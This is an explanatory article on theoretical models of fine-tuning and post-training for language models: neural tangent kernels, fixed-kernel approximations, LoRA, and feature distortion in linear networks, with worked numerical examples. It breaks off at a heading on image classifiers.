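# Solvable theories of fine-tuning and post-training

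## What is a solvable model of training, and why are there so few for fine-tuning?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, and training sets them. Nobody can calculate in advance what training will produce for the networks in commercial use, so engineers run it and look at the result. A solvable model of training is a simplified network, data distribution and training rule for which a theorist can derive the path of learning or its end point with pen and paper. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares such models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which are simple enough to solve exactly and gave physicists intuitions about more complicated systems.

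Most solvable models describe a single training run that starts from random weights. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained in several runs, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. There is much less theory about the later runs, although they largely determine how a chatbot behaves toward its users.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The quantity to maximize, in the notation of the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), is

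$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_{<t}$ for the text before position $t$. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a fully open language model from the Allen Institute for AI whose pretraining text ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. The product of this stage is a base model, and a base model continues text more than it answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

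All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with suitable answers and train the network to reproduce the answers, again by next-token prediction. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and how to follow instructions. Tülu 3 405B, a fully post-trained model, answered Lambert's prompt with one sentence naming Bush and another giving the dates of his two terms.

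Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate network, the reward model, to people's choices, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Lambert stresses that the training signal, unlike that of SFT, applies to whole responses instead of single tokens and includes examples of what to avoid.

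In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from given ones. The answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model's policy is its probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The score may come from a reward model or, in the newer variant with "verifiable rewards", from a program that checks, for example, whether the final number in a solution to a mathematics problem is right. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, describes this program as a deterministic, rule-based verifier.

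### What one training step does

All these stages use some version of gradient descent. The developer chooses a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that is small when the network does well, and repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it fastest:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Theorists mostly work with gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, because it turns a sequence of updates into a differential equation, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. For a single weight that starts at zero and has loss $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, gradient flow gives $\theta(t) = 3(1-e^{-t})$, which is 1.90 at $t = 1$. Ten steps with $\eta = 0.1$ reach 1.95, and a hundred steps with $\eta = 0.01$ reach 1.90.

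A step changes the weights, and the weights serve every input at once, so training on one example also moves the outputs on others. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$, for simplicity a single number, and train on one example with correct answer $y$ and squared-error loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. The weights move by $\eta\,(y-f(x))\,\nabla f(x)$, where the gradient is with respect to the weights. To first order, the output on some other input $x'$ then moves by the dot product of this displacement with $\nabla f(x')$:

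$$\Delta f(x') \approx \eta\,\big(y-f(x)\big)\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how strongly a small training step on $x$ affects the model's output on $x'$.

The smallest network that shows this has two weights in sequence, $f(x) = a\,w\,x$. Its gradient with respect to $(a, w)$ is $(wx, ax)$, so $K(x,x') = (a^2+w^2)\,x\,x'$. If $a = w = 1$ and we train on the input 1 with correct answer 2, the error is 1 and $K(1,3) = 6$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the formula predicts that the output at $x'=3$ will rise by 0.06, from 3 to 3.06. The true value after the step is 3.0603. The two differ slightly because the kernel depends on $a$ and $w$, which change during the step.

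### Two families of solvable models

One way to get exact answers is to ignore that change. Replace the network by its first-order expansion around the starting weights $\theta_0$,

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

and the kernel stays fixed for the whole run. The model can still be a complicated function of its input, but it is linear in its weights, and learning becomes kernel regression. Under gradient flow with squared error, the list $e$ of errors on the training examples obeys $de/dt = -Ke$, where $K$ is now the table of kernel values between all pairs of examples. Suppose there are two examples, each with kernel value 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other. If both errors start out equal, every step on one helps the other, and after two units of time only 5 per cent of the error is left. If the errors have opposite signs the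 examples work against each other, and 37 per cent is left. The end point has a formula too. Write $X$ for the training inputs and $f_0$ for the network before training:

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

The drawback of linearized models is that their features, the quantities a network computes from its input and uses to produce its output, never change. Real networks adapt their features during training, and Simon and colleagues note that linearized models therefore often overestimate how much data learning requires.

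The other family keeps the changing features and gives up complicated functions. A linear network is a stack of layers with nothing nonlinear between them, $f(x) = W_L\cdots W_2W_1x$. The product of the matrices is just one matrix, so the network can only compute linear functions. But the layers multiply one another, so learning is nonlinear in the weights, and some of the behaviour of real deep learning appears. In the two-layer case, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and suitably balanced starting weights, the task splits into independent components. If the target function, the true rule that generates the data, has strength $\sigma$ along one component, the network's own strength $s$ along it follows

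$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(\sigma - s).$$

Growth is slow while $s$ is small, then fast, then slow again near the target. If two components start at $s = 0.01$ with target strengths 4 and 1, the stronger one is half learned at time 0.75, when the weaker one has reached about 4 per cent of its target. The weaker one is half learned only at time 2.3. Saxe and colleagues worked out this staged learning in 2014, and Simon and colleagues point out that it closely resembles the tendency of nonlinear networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

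Whether a network behaves more like the first family or the second depends heavily on the size and balance of its starting weights. In the lazy regime the features hardly change during training, so the NTK hardly changes and kernel regression describes the run well. In the rich regime the features change. The two-weight network, whose feature is the intermediate value $wx$, can train in either regime. Starting from $a = w = 1$, gradient flow towards the answer 2 at input 1 ends at $a = w \approx 1.41$, so the feature grows by 41 per cent and $K(1,1)$ doubles from 2 to 4. Starting from $w = 10$ and $a = 0.1$, which gives the same initial function of $x$, nearly all the movement happens in $a$. The feature grows by less than 0.02 per cent and $K(1,1)$ goes from 100.01 to 100.07.

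Theorists would like a solvable model that is nonlinear in both its data and its weights. Special cases exist, mostly two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, but Simon and colleagues judge that each captures only part of the full behaviour and that no common framework has emerged. This difficulty already arises in ordinary training from scratch.

### What fine-tuning breaks

The calculations above rely on assumptions that are reasonable for a first training run, but fine-tuning and the rest of post-training violate several of them at once.

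Training from random weights is easier to analyze because, in a very wide network, the kernel is almost the same for every random draw, so a theorist can compute it from the architecture alone. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) contrasts this uninformative start, typical of single-task theory, with the highly structured start of fine-tuning, where the weights already encode related tasks. The kernel then depends on the particular pretrained weights, which can't be determined from the network's outputs. The two small networks in the lazy and rich example both compute $f(x) = x$, yet their kernels differ by a factor of fifty, and so does the effect of the first fine-tuning step at a given learning rate. A theorist must therefore either solve pretraining as well or make assumptions about the weights it produces.

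The fine-tuned model also depends on two datasets, where the ordinary theory has one, and on the task overlap, which is how far the new task relies on the same features as the old one. The staged learning of linear networks illustrates the effect of overlap. If pretraining did not use the weak component and left it at 0.01, fine-tuning takes 2.3 units of time to learn half of it. If pretraining did use that component and left it at 0.5, it is already half learned when fine-tuning begins, ahead of the strong one. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) needs separate quantities for the features active in pretraining, those the new task shares and those it adds, even in diagonal linear networks, which are about the simplest networks whose features change.

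The loss also makes fine-tuning hard to solve. Squared error made $de/dt = -Ke$ a linear equation because the push on each output is proportional to its distance from the target. Language models train on the logarithm of a probability, so the push fades as the probability of the right answer approaches 1, but never quite stops. Take a yes-or-no question with the kernel fixed at 1 and both answers equally likely at first. Gradient flow needs about 10 units of time to bring the probability of the right answer to 90 per cent and about 103 to bring it to 99 per cent, and it never reaches 100. One such example is still solvable, but several that influence each other through the kernel generally have no closed formula. Preference losses add another complication because they reward a gap between two answers and set no target value for either.

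Reinforcement learning removes a more basic simplification, the fixed training set. In kernel regression, the inputs $X$ stay fixed as the weights change, but in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so each update changes the data for the next. A model that solves a problem one time in ten gets about two successes in twenty attempts, and about ten once it solves the problem half the time. The equation for the weights therefore has to include the changing data distribution, and an error early in the calculation affects every later step.

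The last assumption concerns what the theory should predict. Learning theorists mostly try to predict the average error on new examples from the same source as the training data, and for kernel regression they can often do so very accurately. People who post-train a chatbot care at least as much about its behaviour out of distribution, on kinds of input absent from that stage of training. For example, they may want to know whether training on code will change the model's medical advice. They can't predict this from an average over the training distribution. They need the kernel's values between particular, distant inputs, and in a pretrained network those values depend on all of pretraining.

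### How thin the theory is

The survey by Simon and colleagues is a fair place to measure the result, since its fourteen authors set out to make the most optimistic case they could for a theory of deep learning. They posted it in April 2026 and revised it in November. The revised version lists ten open directions that they expect theory to settle within a decade, a confidence that, as they acknowledge, many in the field do not share. The list covers:

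- solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning
- the structure of natural data
- a possible built-in preference for simple functions
- a formal definition of features
- the relation of finite networks to infinite ones
- the elimination of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers now tune by hand
- the exponents of scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and data
- the curvature of the loss
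- the choice of optimizer
- the similarity of the features that different models learn

None of the ten is about fine-tuning or post-training. Reinforcement learning appears in the last question under the first direction, as one of three modern kinds of training that a solvable model might someday apply to.

The list covers priorities rather than all existing work, and the same survey does briefly mention fine-tuning, citing evidence that language models stay close to the linearized regime during it. There is also more work under a broader definition of theory. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, sorts the literature into six stages, one of which is alignment, though it concludes that the models' internal operations remain poorly understood. Specialists in the narrower field also report a gap. Boursier and Flammarion call the literature on fine-tuning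 from pretrained weights limited compared with the vast literature on single tasks, and *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) describes the way fine-tuning draws on pretraining as poorly understood. Researchers introducing a new result do have some reason to overstate the gap it fills.

Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, with about 47 days for base training and 9 for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that the team ran each post-training stage several times during those nine days to find workable settings, because theory for post-training, and for reinforcement learning in particular, is less developed than theory for pretraining. For supervised fine-tuning alone, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each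 on 256 processors for 36 hours. In pretraining, theory shows how to scale certain settings with a network's width, so engineers can tune them on a small model and carry them over to a large one.

The gap has been narrowing for some years. Boursier and Flammarion cite theoretical work on fine-tuning from pretrained weights from as early as 2021, and several more papers appeared in 2026, including ones by Anguita, Boursier and Declèves, each with colleagues. These three papers model the structured start and the relation between the old task and the new. They still assume squared error, a fixed training set and test data from the same source as the fine-tuning data, so their contribution is limited to supervised post-training.

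## When does fine-tuning act like regression with a fixed kernel?

The simplest theory of fine-tuning uses the linearized model of ordinary training, but expands the network around its pretrained weights instead of random ones. Anyone with those weights can compute the kernel from the gradients of the output at each input of interest. If the kernel stays fixed throughout fine-tuning, a single matrix calculation gives the fine-tuned model without any training.

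### The prediction formula

Write $g(x) = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ for the gradient at the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, and $f_0$ for the base model. The linearized output is $f_0(x) + g(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$. Every gradient step on a training example $x_i$ adds some multiple of $g(x_i)$ to the weights, whatever the loss. After any number of steps, then,

$$\theta - \theta_0 = \sum_i \alpha_i\, g(x_i), \qquad f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i\, K(x,x_i).$$

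The numbers $\alpha_i$, one per training example, now determine the whole effect of fine-tuning, even if the network has billions of weights. With squared error, training ends when the outputs on the training inputs $X$ equal the answers $y$, which requires $K(X,X)\,\alpha = y - f_0(X)$. The solution, $\alpha = K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big)$, yields the earlier end-point formula for linearized models, with the base model as $f_0$.

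A penalty of strength $\sigma$ on moving away from the pretrained weights replaces $K(X,X)$ by $K(X,X)+\sigma I$, which makes the changes smaller.

Take two inputs with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Each has kernel value 1 with itself and 0.6 with the other. Training only on the first input to raise its output by 1 changes the weights by $(1,0)$, which also raises the second output by 0.6. To keep the second output fixed, a developer can add the second input to the training set with its current output as the target. The formula then gives $\alpha = (1.5625, -0.9375)$ and a weight change of $(1,-0.75)$. The first output still rises by 1 and the second stays the same, but the output for a third input with gradient $(0,1)$, which the first run did not change, falls by 0.75.

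### Why a small initial error keeps the features fixed

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning real language models acts like regression with a fixed kernel. If it does, the well-understood theory of kernel regression could explain why a model with more than 100 million weights can learn from a few dozen examples without overfitting. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that kernel regression with the gradients of pretrained image networks came within 6 percentage points of real fine-tuning on several tasks.

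Their definition of kernel behaviour has two conditions. The change in the output at each step must be close to its first-order approximation (linearization), and the gradients $g(x)$ must stay close to their starting values (fixed features). The gradients are called features because the linearized model combines them linearly.

The argument depends on $\chi$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For squared error $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, $\chi$ is the error $f-y$. Every gradient step moves the weights in proportion to $\chi$. If the pretrained model is nearly right from the start, the weights reach a solution before the gradients of the output with respect to the weights change much.

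An appendix shows this in a three-layer linear network, $f(x) = V^\top W U x$, with $V$ frozen. One step on the input $x_1$ changes both $W$ and $U$, and the output on $x$ moves by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\chi\,K(x,x_1) + \eta_W\eta_U\,\chi^2\,\|V\|^2\,(x_1\cdot x)\,f_0(x_1),$$

where $K$ absorbs the learning rates $\eta_W$ and $\eta_U$. The first term is the kernel prediction. The second comes from the two matrices changing together, and it shrinks with the square of the error.

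With one unit per layer, all three weights equal to 1, an input of 1 and both learning rates set to 0.1, the output starts at 1. If the correct answer is 2, one step raises the output by 0.21, of which the kernel accounts for 0.20. If the correct answer is 1.1, one step raises it by 0.0201, with 0.02 from the kernel. The correction, which is the rest of the change, is 5 per cent of the kernel term in the first case and 0.5 per cent in the second. Over the whole run, the kernel without the learning rates grows from 2 to 4 in the first case and from 2 to 2.2 in the second.

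For general architectures, including transformers, Malladi and colleagues take the limit of an infinitely wide network. They call a task natural if $\chi$ goes to zero on every example as the width grows. They prove that fine-tuning on a natural task shows kernel behaviour, given some technical conditions on how the network scales. Naturalness is a strong assumption, since it means that an infinitely wide base model would solve the task before any fine-tuning.

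Prompts make the assumption more plausible. The older way of fine-tuning a classifier adds a new output layer to the base model, and the initial error is large however good the base model is. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds words to the input instead. For example, it can add "It was" and a blank after a film review, then classify the review by comparing the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. This turns the task into word prediction, which the model has already practiced in pretraining.

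Malladi and colleagues roughly checked naturalness by comparing two versions of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks. The larger version is a third wider, and also deeper. From the smaller version to the larger, the average size of $\chi$ before fine-tuning fell on four of nine tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three, which gives little support to the assumption.

The theory also needs changes for Adam, the usual optimizer, which rescales each weight's step according to the history of its gradients. Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam moves every weight by nearly the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The matching kernel is $g(x)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g(x'))$, where $x'$ is the training input, and it isn't symmetric. In the two-input example the sign vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so a step of size $\eta$ on the first input moves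 the second output by $0.6\eta$, while a step on the second moves the first by $\eta$. These steps no longer shrink with the error, so the proof, which covers only early training, has to assume a smaller learning rate when the initial error is smaller. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

### The tests on 14 language tasks

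Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks, including sentiment, news topics, paraphrase and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). For each task they drew five small training sets, with 16 or 64 examples per label, and compared prompt-based fine-tuning with kernel regression. Kernel regression consistently reached at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned score on 12 tasks, and on 8 of these fine-tuning also met both conditions for kernel behaviour. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five tasks, with 64 examples per label and ordinary gradient descent.

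| Task | Labels | Base model | Fixed kernel | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 79.0 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| RTE (entailment) | 2 | 53.1 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 3 | 48.1 | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 3 | 49.8 | 65.5 | 77.3 |
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 27.4 | 77.8 | 93.2 |

The thresholds behind the count of eight are lenient, and Malladi and colleagues acknowledge setting them by hand. The linearized model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. A kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed by less than 200 per cent on average. On SST-2, one of the successes, the average change was 39 per cent with 16 examples per label and 66 per cent with 64.

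Six tasks did not show kernel behaviour consistently. On one of them, AG News, the kernel classified well, but the best fine-tuning runs used learning rates too large for the linear approximation. The failure was worst on MNLI. Malladi and colleagues took the weight change from real fine-tuning on 16 examples per label and inserted it into the linearized model. The linearized model scored 43.6 per cent, which is worse than the base model before fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned network scored 56.8 per cent.

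They blame poor prompts for most of the failures. The TREC prompt was just a blank and a colon, and the MNLI prompt put "Maybe" between two sentences where it made no grammatical sense. An experiment on SST-2 with 16 examples per label supports this explanation. When they removed the prompt's words and left only the blank, the accuracy of fine-tuning fell from 89.0 to 88.1 per cent, while that of the kernel fell from 88.3 to 78.3 per cent.

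The evidence supports the proposed mechanism less well. Under this mechanism, the kernel should work better when the base model is already good at the task. But the base model is near chance on RTE, where the kernel works, and well above chance on MNLI and SNLI, where it doesn't. Malladi and colleagues do not explain this.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

A fixed kernel may also explain why training very few parameters can be enough to fine-tune a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$. Training changes only $B$, which starts at zero, and $A$, which starts at random values. The rank is the number $k$ of rows in $A$.

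For one layer, let $h_i$ be its input on example $i$ and $d_i$ the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. Full fine-tuning contributes $(d_i\cdot d_j)(h_i\cdot h_j)$ to the kernel. LoRA contributes $(d_i\cdot d_j)(Ah_i\cdot Ah_j)$, where $A$ projects the layer's inputs onto $k$ random directions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on random projections, this projection nearly preserves inner products if $k$ is large enough. Malladi and colleagues conclude that LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, and so nearly the same outcome. The required rank $k$ grows with the logarithm of the number of training examples.

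The guarantee is weak at realistic ranks. With $N$ examples and LoRA rank $k$, the chance that some kernel entry is off by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its maximum possible size is at most $4N^2e^{-(\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3)k/4}$. For 32 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound drops below 1 only when $k$ exceeds about 3,700, nearly five times the width of RoBERTa-base. The experiments used a rank of 8, where the bound guarantees nothing, but with 16 examples per label the LoRA kernel still scored 88.1 per cent on SST-2, against 88.3 for the full kernel. The gap was wider on RTE, 56.2 against 60.0.

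Later work has refined this account. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) shows that, for a simple linear model, the LoRA kernel differs from the full fine-tuning kernel only by a constant factor on one of its two components. Engineers can adjust this factor through LoRA's settings. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) proves that gradient descent on a linearized network can find the best low-rank solution without getting trapped in a worse one. Both results assume kernel behaviour, and the second relies on Malladi and colleagues for evidence that it occurs.

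### Larger models and longer runs

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the NTK of a transformer with pretrained weights stays stable during fine-tuning if the network is wide enough. Measurements are needed to tell whether real models are wide enough.

Measurements support the linear approximation when the weights change little. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) tested models of 7 to 34 billion parameters and reports a first-order approximation error below 0.1% on both tasks for the largest, CodeLlama-34B. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) reports that linearization holds in twelve language models. However, it started from a model already trained on all the tasks together, so fine-tuning on a subset had little left to change.

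Testing whether the kernel stays fixed is harder. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the kernels of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during LoRA fine-tuning. The kernels changed in size, but their cosine similarity with the starting kernel stayed above 0.99. Growth in size alone speeds up training without changing the solution it reaches, so the paper argues that the initial kernel is a good enough approximation.

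A cosine of 0.99 can hide a large change, though. Suppose two examples each have kernel value 1 with themselves, and their kernel value with each other falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The cosine between the old and new kernels is 0.993. But the rate at which training can push the two outputs apart, which is 1 minus the kernel value between the examples, triples from 0.1 to 0.3.

Engineers can also force a model to stay near the linear regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. They prove a bound on the distance between the fine-tuned network and its linearized version, but the bound grows without limit as training continues. In tests of LoRA on RoBERTa-base, they measured the gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability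 distributions agree. On SST-2 the gap was 0.54 without the penalty. For scale, a 90 per cent prediction diverges from an even guess by 0.37. The strongest penalty reduced the gap to 0.32 but lowered accuracy from 91.6 to 89.3 per cent, while a weak one slightly increased the gap. These results cast doubt on the title's claim that linearization explains fine-tuning.

The fixed-kernel picture fails in long supervised fine-tuning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, took published reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and inserted their actual weight changes into the linear expansion around each model's starting point. Two of the models started from Qwen3-8B-Base, one trained by supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and code, the other by reinforcement learning on mathematics. For the supervised model, the KL divergence between the real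 model and the linear approximation was 17.9, which means the approximation gave the tokens that the real model favours probabilities about 60 million times too low, as a geometric average. For the reinforcement learning model, the divergence was 0.04, an error of about 4 per cent. The other supervised run gave 12.7, and the other three reinforcement learning runs gave between 0.05 and 0.13.

Measurements of the kernel on 256 examples in a 3-billion-parameter model were consistent with this. The kernel barely changed under reinforcement learning but changed substantially under supervised fine-tuning, so a theory built for supervised fine-tuning fits reinforcement learning better. But Nguyen and colleagues took the weight changes from real training runs, so they showed only that the network responds linearly to those changes, not that a fixed kernel would have predicted them. The fit also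 began to break down when they extended reinforcement learning on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps.

Training length and learning rate matter in supervised fine-tuning too. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used a second-order expansion around the pretrained weights to predict how much fine-tuning would raise the loss on the pretraining data. The prediction was close for small learning rates and few training tokens, but it increasingly overestimated the rise in loss as either grew.

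### What a fixed kernel can and cannot predict

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes NTK theory as covering only nearly fixed gradient features, so the theory can't represent a feature that grows, disappears or turns into another. This is its main limitation, and better measurements won't remove it. In the theory, an input whose gradient is perpendicular to every training gradient keeps its old output throughout training.

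In the earlier example of staged learning, the two-layer linear network takes only 2.3 units of time to half learn the weak component that pretraining left at 0.01, because its kernel along that component grows from 0.02 to 2 by the end of learning. With the kernel frozen at 0.02, the linearized model takes 34 units. The fixed-kernel theory is inaccurate where the task overlap is low, and it can't describe the damage that fine-tuning does to pretrained features.

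Defenders of the fixed-kernel approximation can reply that many useful questions concern short runs or single examples, where the kernel has little time to change. One such question is how much a given training example contributed to the result. In the two-input example, removing the second training example changes the third output from $-0.75$ to 0, and the formula gives this change without retraining.

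Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use the same shortcut to compute Shapley values in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*. The Shapley value of an example is the average change in test accuracy from adding it to subsets of the other examples. Computing it would ordinarily require a separate fine-tuning run for every subset. They instead compute the kernel once for the whole training set, then take the block for each sampled subset and solve a small regression. The resulting scores are better than those of other methods for finding wrong labels and choosing which data to keep.

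A kernel that is not quite fixed still works for choosing training data, perhaps because this needs only a rough ranking. Wang, Liu and colleagues ranked general-purpose examples by their average kernel value with 1,000 examples from a specialist field such as medicine or law, and added the top 9,000 to the training set. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 8.7 points on average, compared with 0.8 from the specialist data alone. Some of the gain came from having more data, since randomly chosen examples also helped, but examples chosen with the kernel helped more.

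Forecasts of a whole run's performance are less reliable. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) reports a correlation of at most 0.6 between estimated and true performance on random combinations of three datasets. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried to forecast performance from the kernel's condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Computing the kernel took about four minutes for their largest dataset, compared with nearly 13 hours for fine-tuning. The condition number separated easy tasks from hard ones fairly well, but it was a poor guide to which layers to train. On film reviews from IMDb, two choices of layers had condition numbers of 179 and 5,899 but accuracies of 89.56 and 89.50 per cent.

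The least demanding use of the kernel is to predict a single training step from the kernel measured just before it. This requires linearization but not fixed features, and theorists use it to analyze preference training and the spread of traits between models through unrelated data. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measured how far the loss after each step differed from its first-order prediction, and found small errors in most post-training settings. The errors were larger in DPO, but still smaller than the predicted change in loss.

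## How does fine-tuning damage pretrained features in linear networks?

Linear networks with at least two layers can describe the damage that the fixed-kernel theory leaves out, and theorists can often solve exactly for the network that fine-tuning produces.

With a single layer the kernel never changes, so the earlier end-point formula is exact. Let the pretrained function be $\theta_S\cdot x$ and the new target function $\theta_T\cdot x$. Write $P_\parallel$ for the projection onto the space that the training inputs span, and $P_\perp$ for the projection onto everything perpendicular to it. Fine-tuning then ends at

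$$\theta_\infty = P_\parallel\theta_T + P_\perp\theta_S.$$

A one-layer linear model learns the new task in the input directions its training data covers and keeps its pretrained weights in the others. If it starts as $x_1+x_2$ and trains only on the input $(1,0)$ with target 2, its weights go from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$. In a two-layer model, all input directions share the same output weights, so fine-tuning can also change predictions in directions without training data.

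### A good feature, distorted

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traced the damage to the common practice of adding an untrained output layer to a pretrained network and then training all the layers together. The smallest case is the network $f(x) = v\,(b\cdot x)$, with one feature $b\cdot x$ and one output weight $v$. Suppose pretraining has produced $b = (1,1)$ and the true answer for the new task is $x_1+x_2$, so the feature is already perfect. The output weight starts at $v=0$, and the only training example is $x=(1,0)$ with answer 1.

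Training $v$ alone gives $v=1$. The network then computes $x_1+x_2$, which is right everywhere, including in the direction that the training data never touched.

Training both layers by gradient flow on half the squared error gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = (1-vb_1)\,b_1,\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = (1-vb_1)\,v,\qquad \frac{db_2}{dt}=0.$$

The weight $b_2$ doesn't change during training, because the second component of the training input is zero. Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ shows that $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate, so $v^2-b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of $-1$. Training stops when $vb_1=1$. These two conditions give $v^4+v^2-1=0$, so $v\approx0.786$ and $b_1\approx1.272$. The network now fits its training example exactly, but at the unseen input $(0,1)$ it outputs $vb_2\approx0.786$ instead of 1.

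Part of the increase in the output came from $b_1$, so $v$ stopped below 1. This value of $v$ works for the first input component, but the second required $v=1$ because $b_2$ had not grown.

The fixed-kernel theory does not predict this. At the start, the kernel value between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is 1, the same as between $(1,0)$ and itself, so the linearized model predicts the correct output of 1 at the unseen input $(0,1)$. During actual fine-tuning, the ratio of the two kernel values falls from 1 to 0.57.

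### The general theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove a version for $k$ features, $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, where the true function is $v_\star^\top B_\star x$ and the pretrained $B_0$ lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $B_\star$, up to a rotation. As in the example, $B$ never changes along directions perpendicular to all the training inputs. At every moment of fine-tuning, the mean squared error out of distribution, $L_{\text{ood}}$, satisfies

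$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\vartheta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\varepsilon\right).$$

Here $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the true function as a single vector, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is small if the test inputs barely vary in some direction. The angle $\vartheta$ is the largest between the space of pretrained features and the space without training data. The quantity $\varphi^2 = |(v_0\cdot v_\star)^2-(v_\star\cdot v_\star)^2|$ measures how wrong the output layer $v_0$ is at the start.

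The proof shows that if $v$ starts far from $v_\star$, fine-tuning can't make the error small both on the training inputs and where there is no data. The features don't change where there is no data, so a small error there requires $v$ to move close to $v_\star$. But quantities like $v^2-b_1^2$ are conserved, so moving $v$ that far also changes the features on the training inputs, which causes errors there.

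The theorem requires $b$ to have length 1, so in the example we take $b=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. We also add a third input, which the true function ignores, to meet a condition on dimensions. For test inputs that vary equally in all directions, the lower bound on the root-mean-square error is 0.24. The actual error falls during training and ends at 0.38.

Training only the output layer, known as linear probing, has zero error in this setting if the features are perfect. But in distribution, full fine-tuning does better when the features are slightly wrong, because it can correct them and fit the data exactly, which training only the output layer generally cannot do.

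Since the damage depends on $\varphi$, the theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to train the output layer first and then train everything. In the example, the first stage gives $v=1$, the error is zero, and the second stage changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues have a proof that the remedy works, but only for the case of perfect features, where the second stage is unnecessary. They could not bound the error from above for imperfect features, so the evidence that the method helps in practice comes from experiments.

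### Tests on image classifiers

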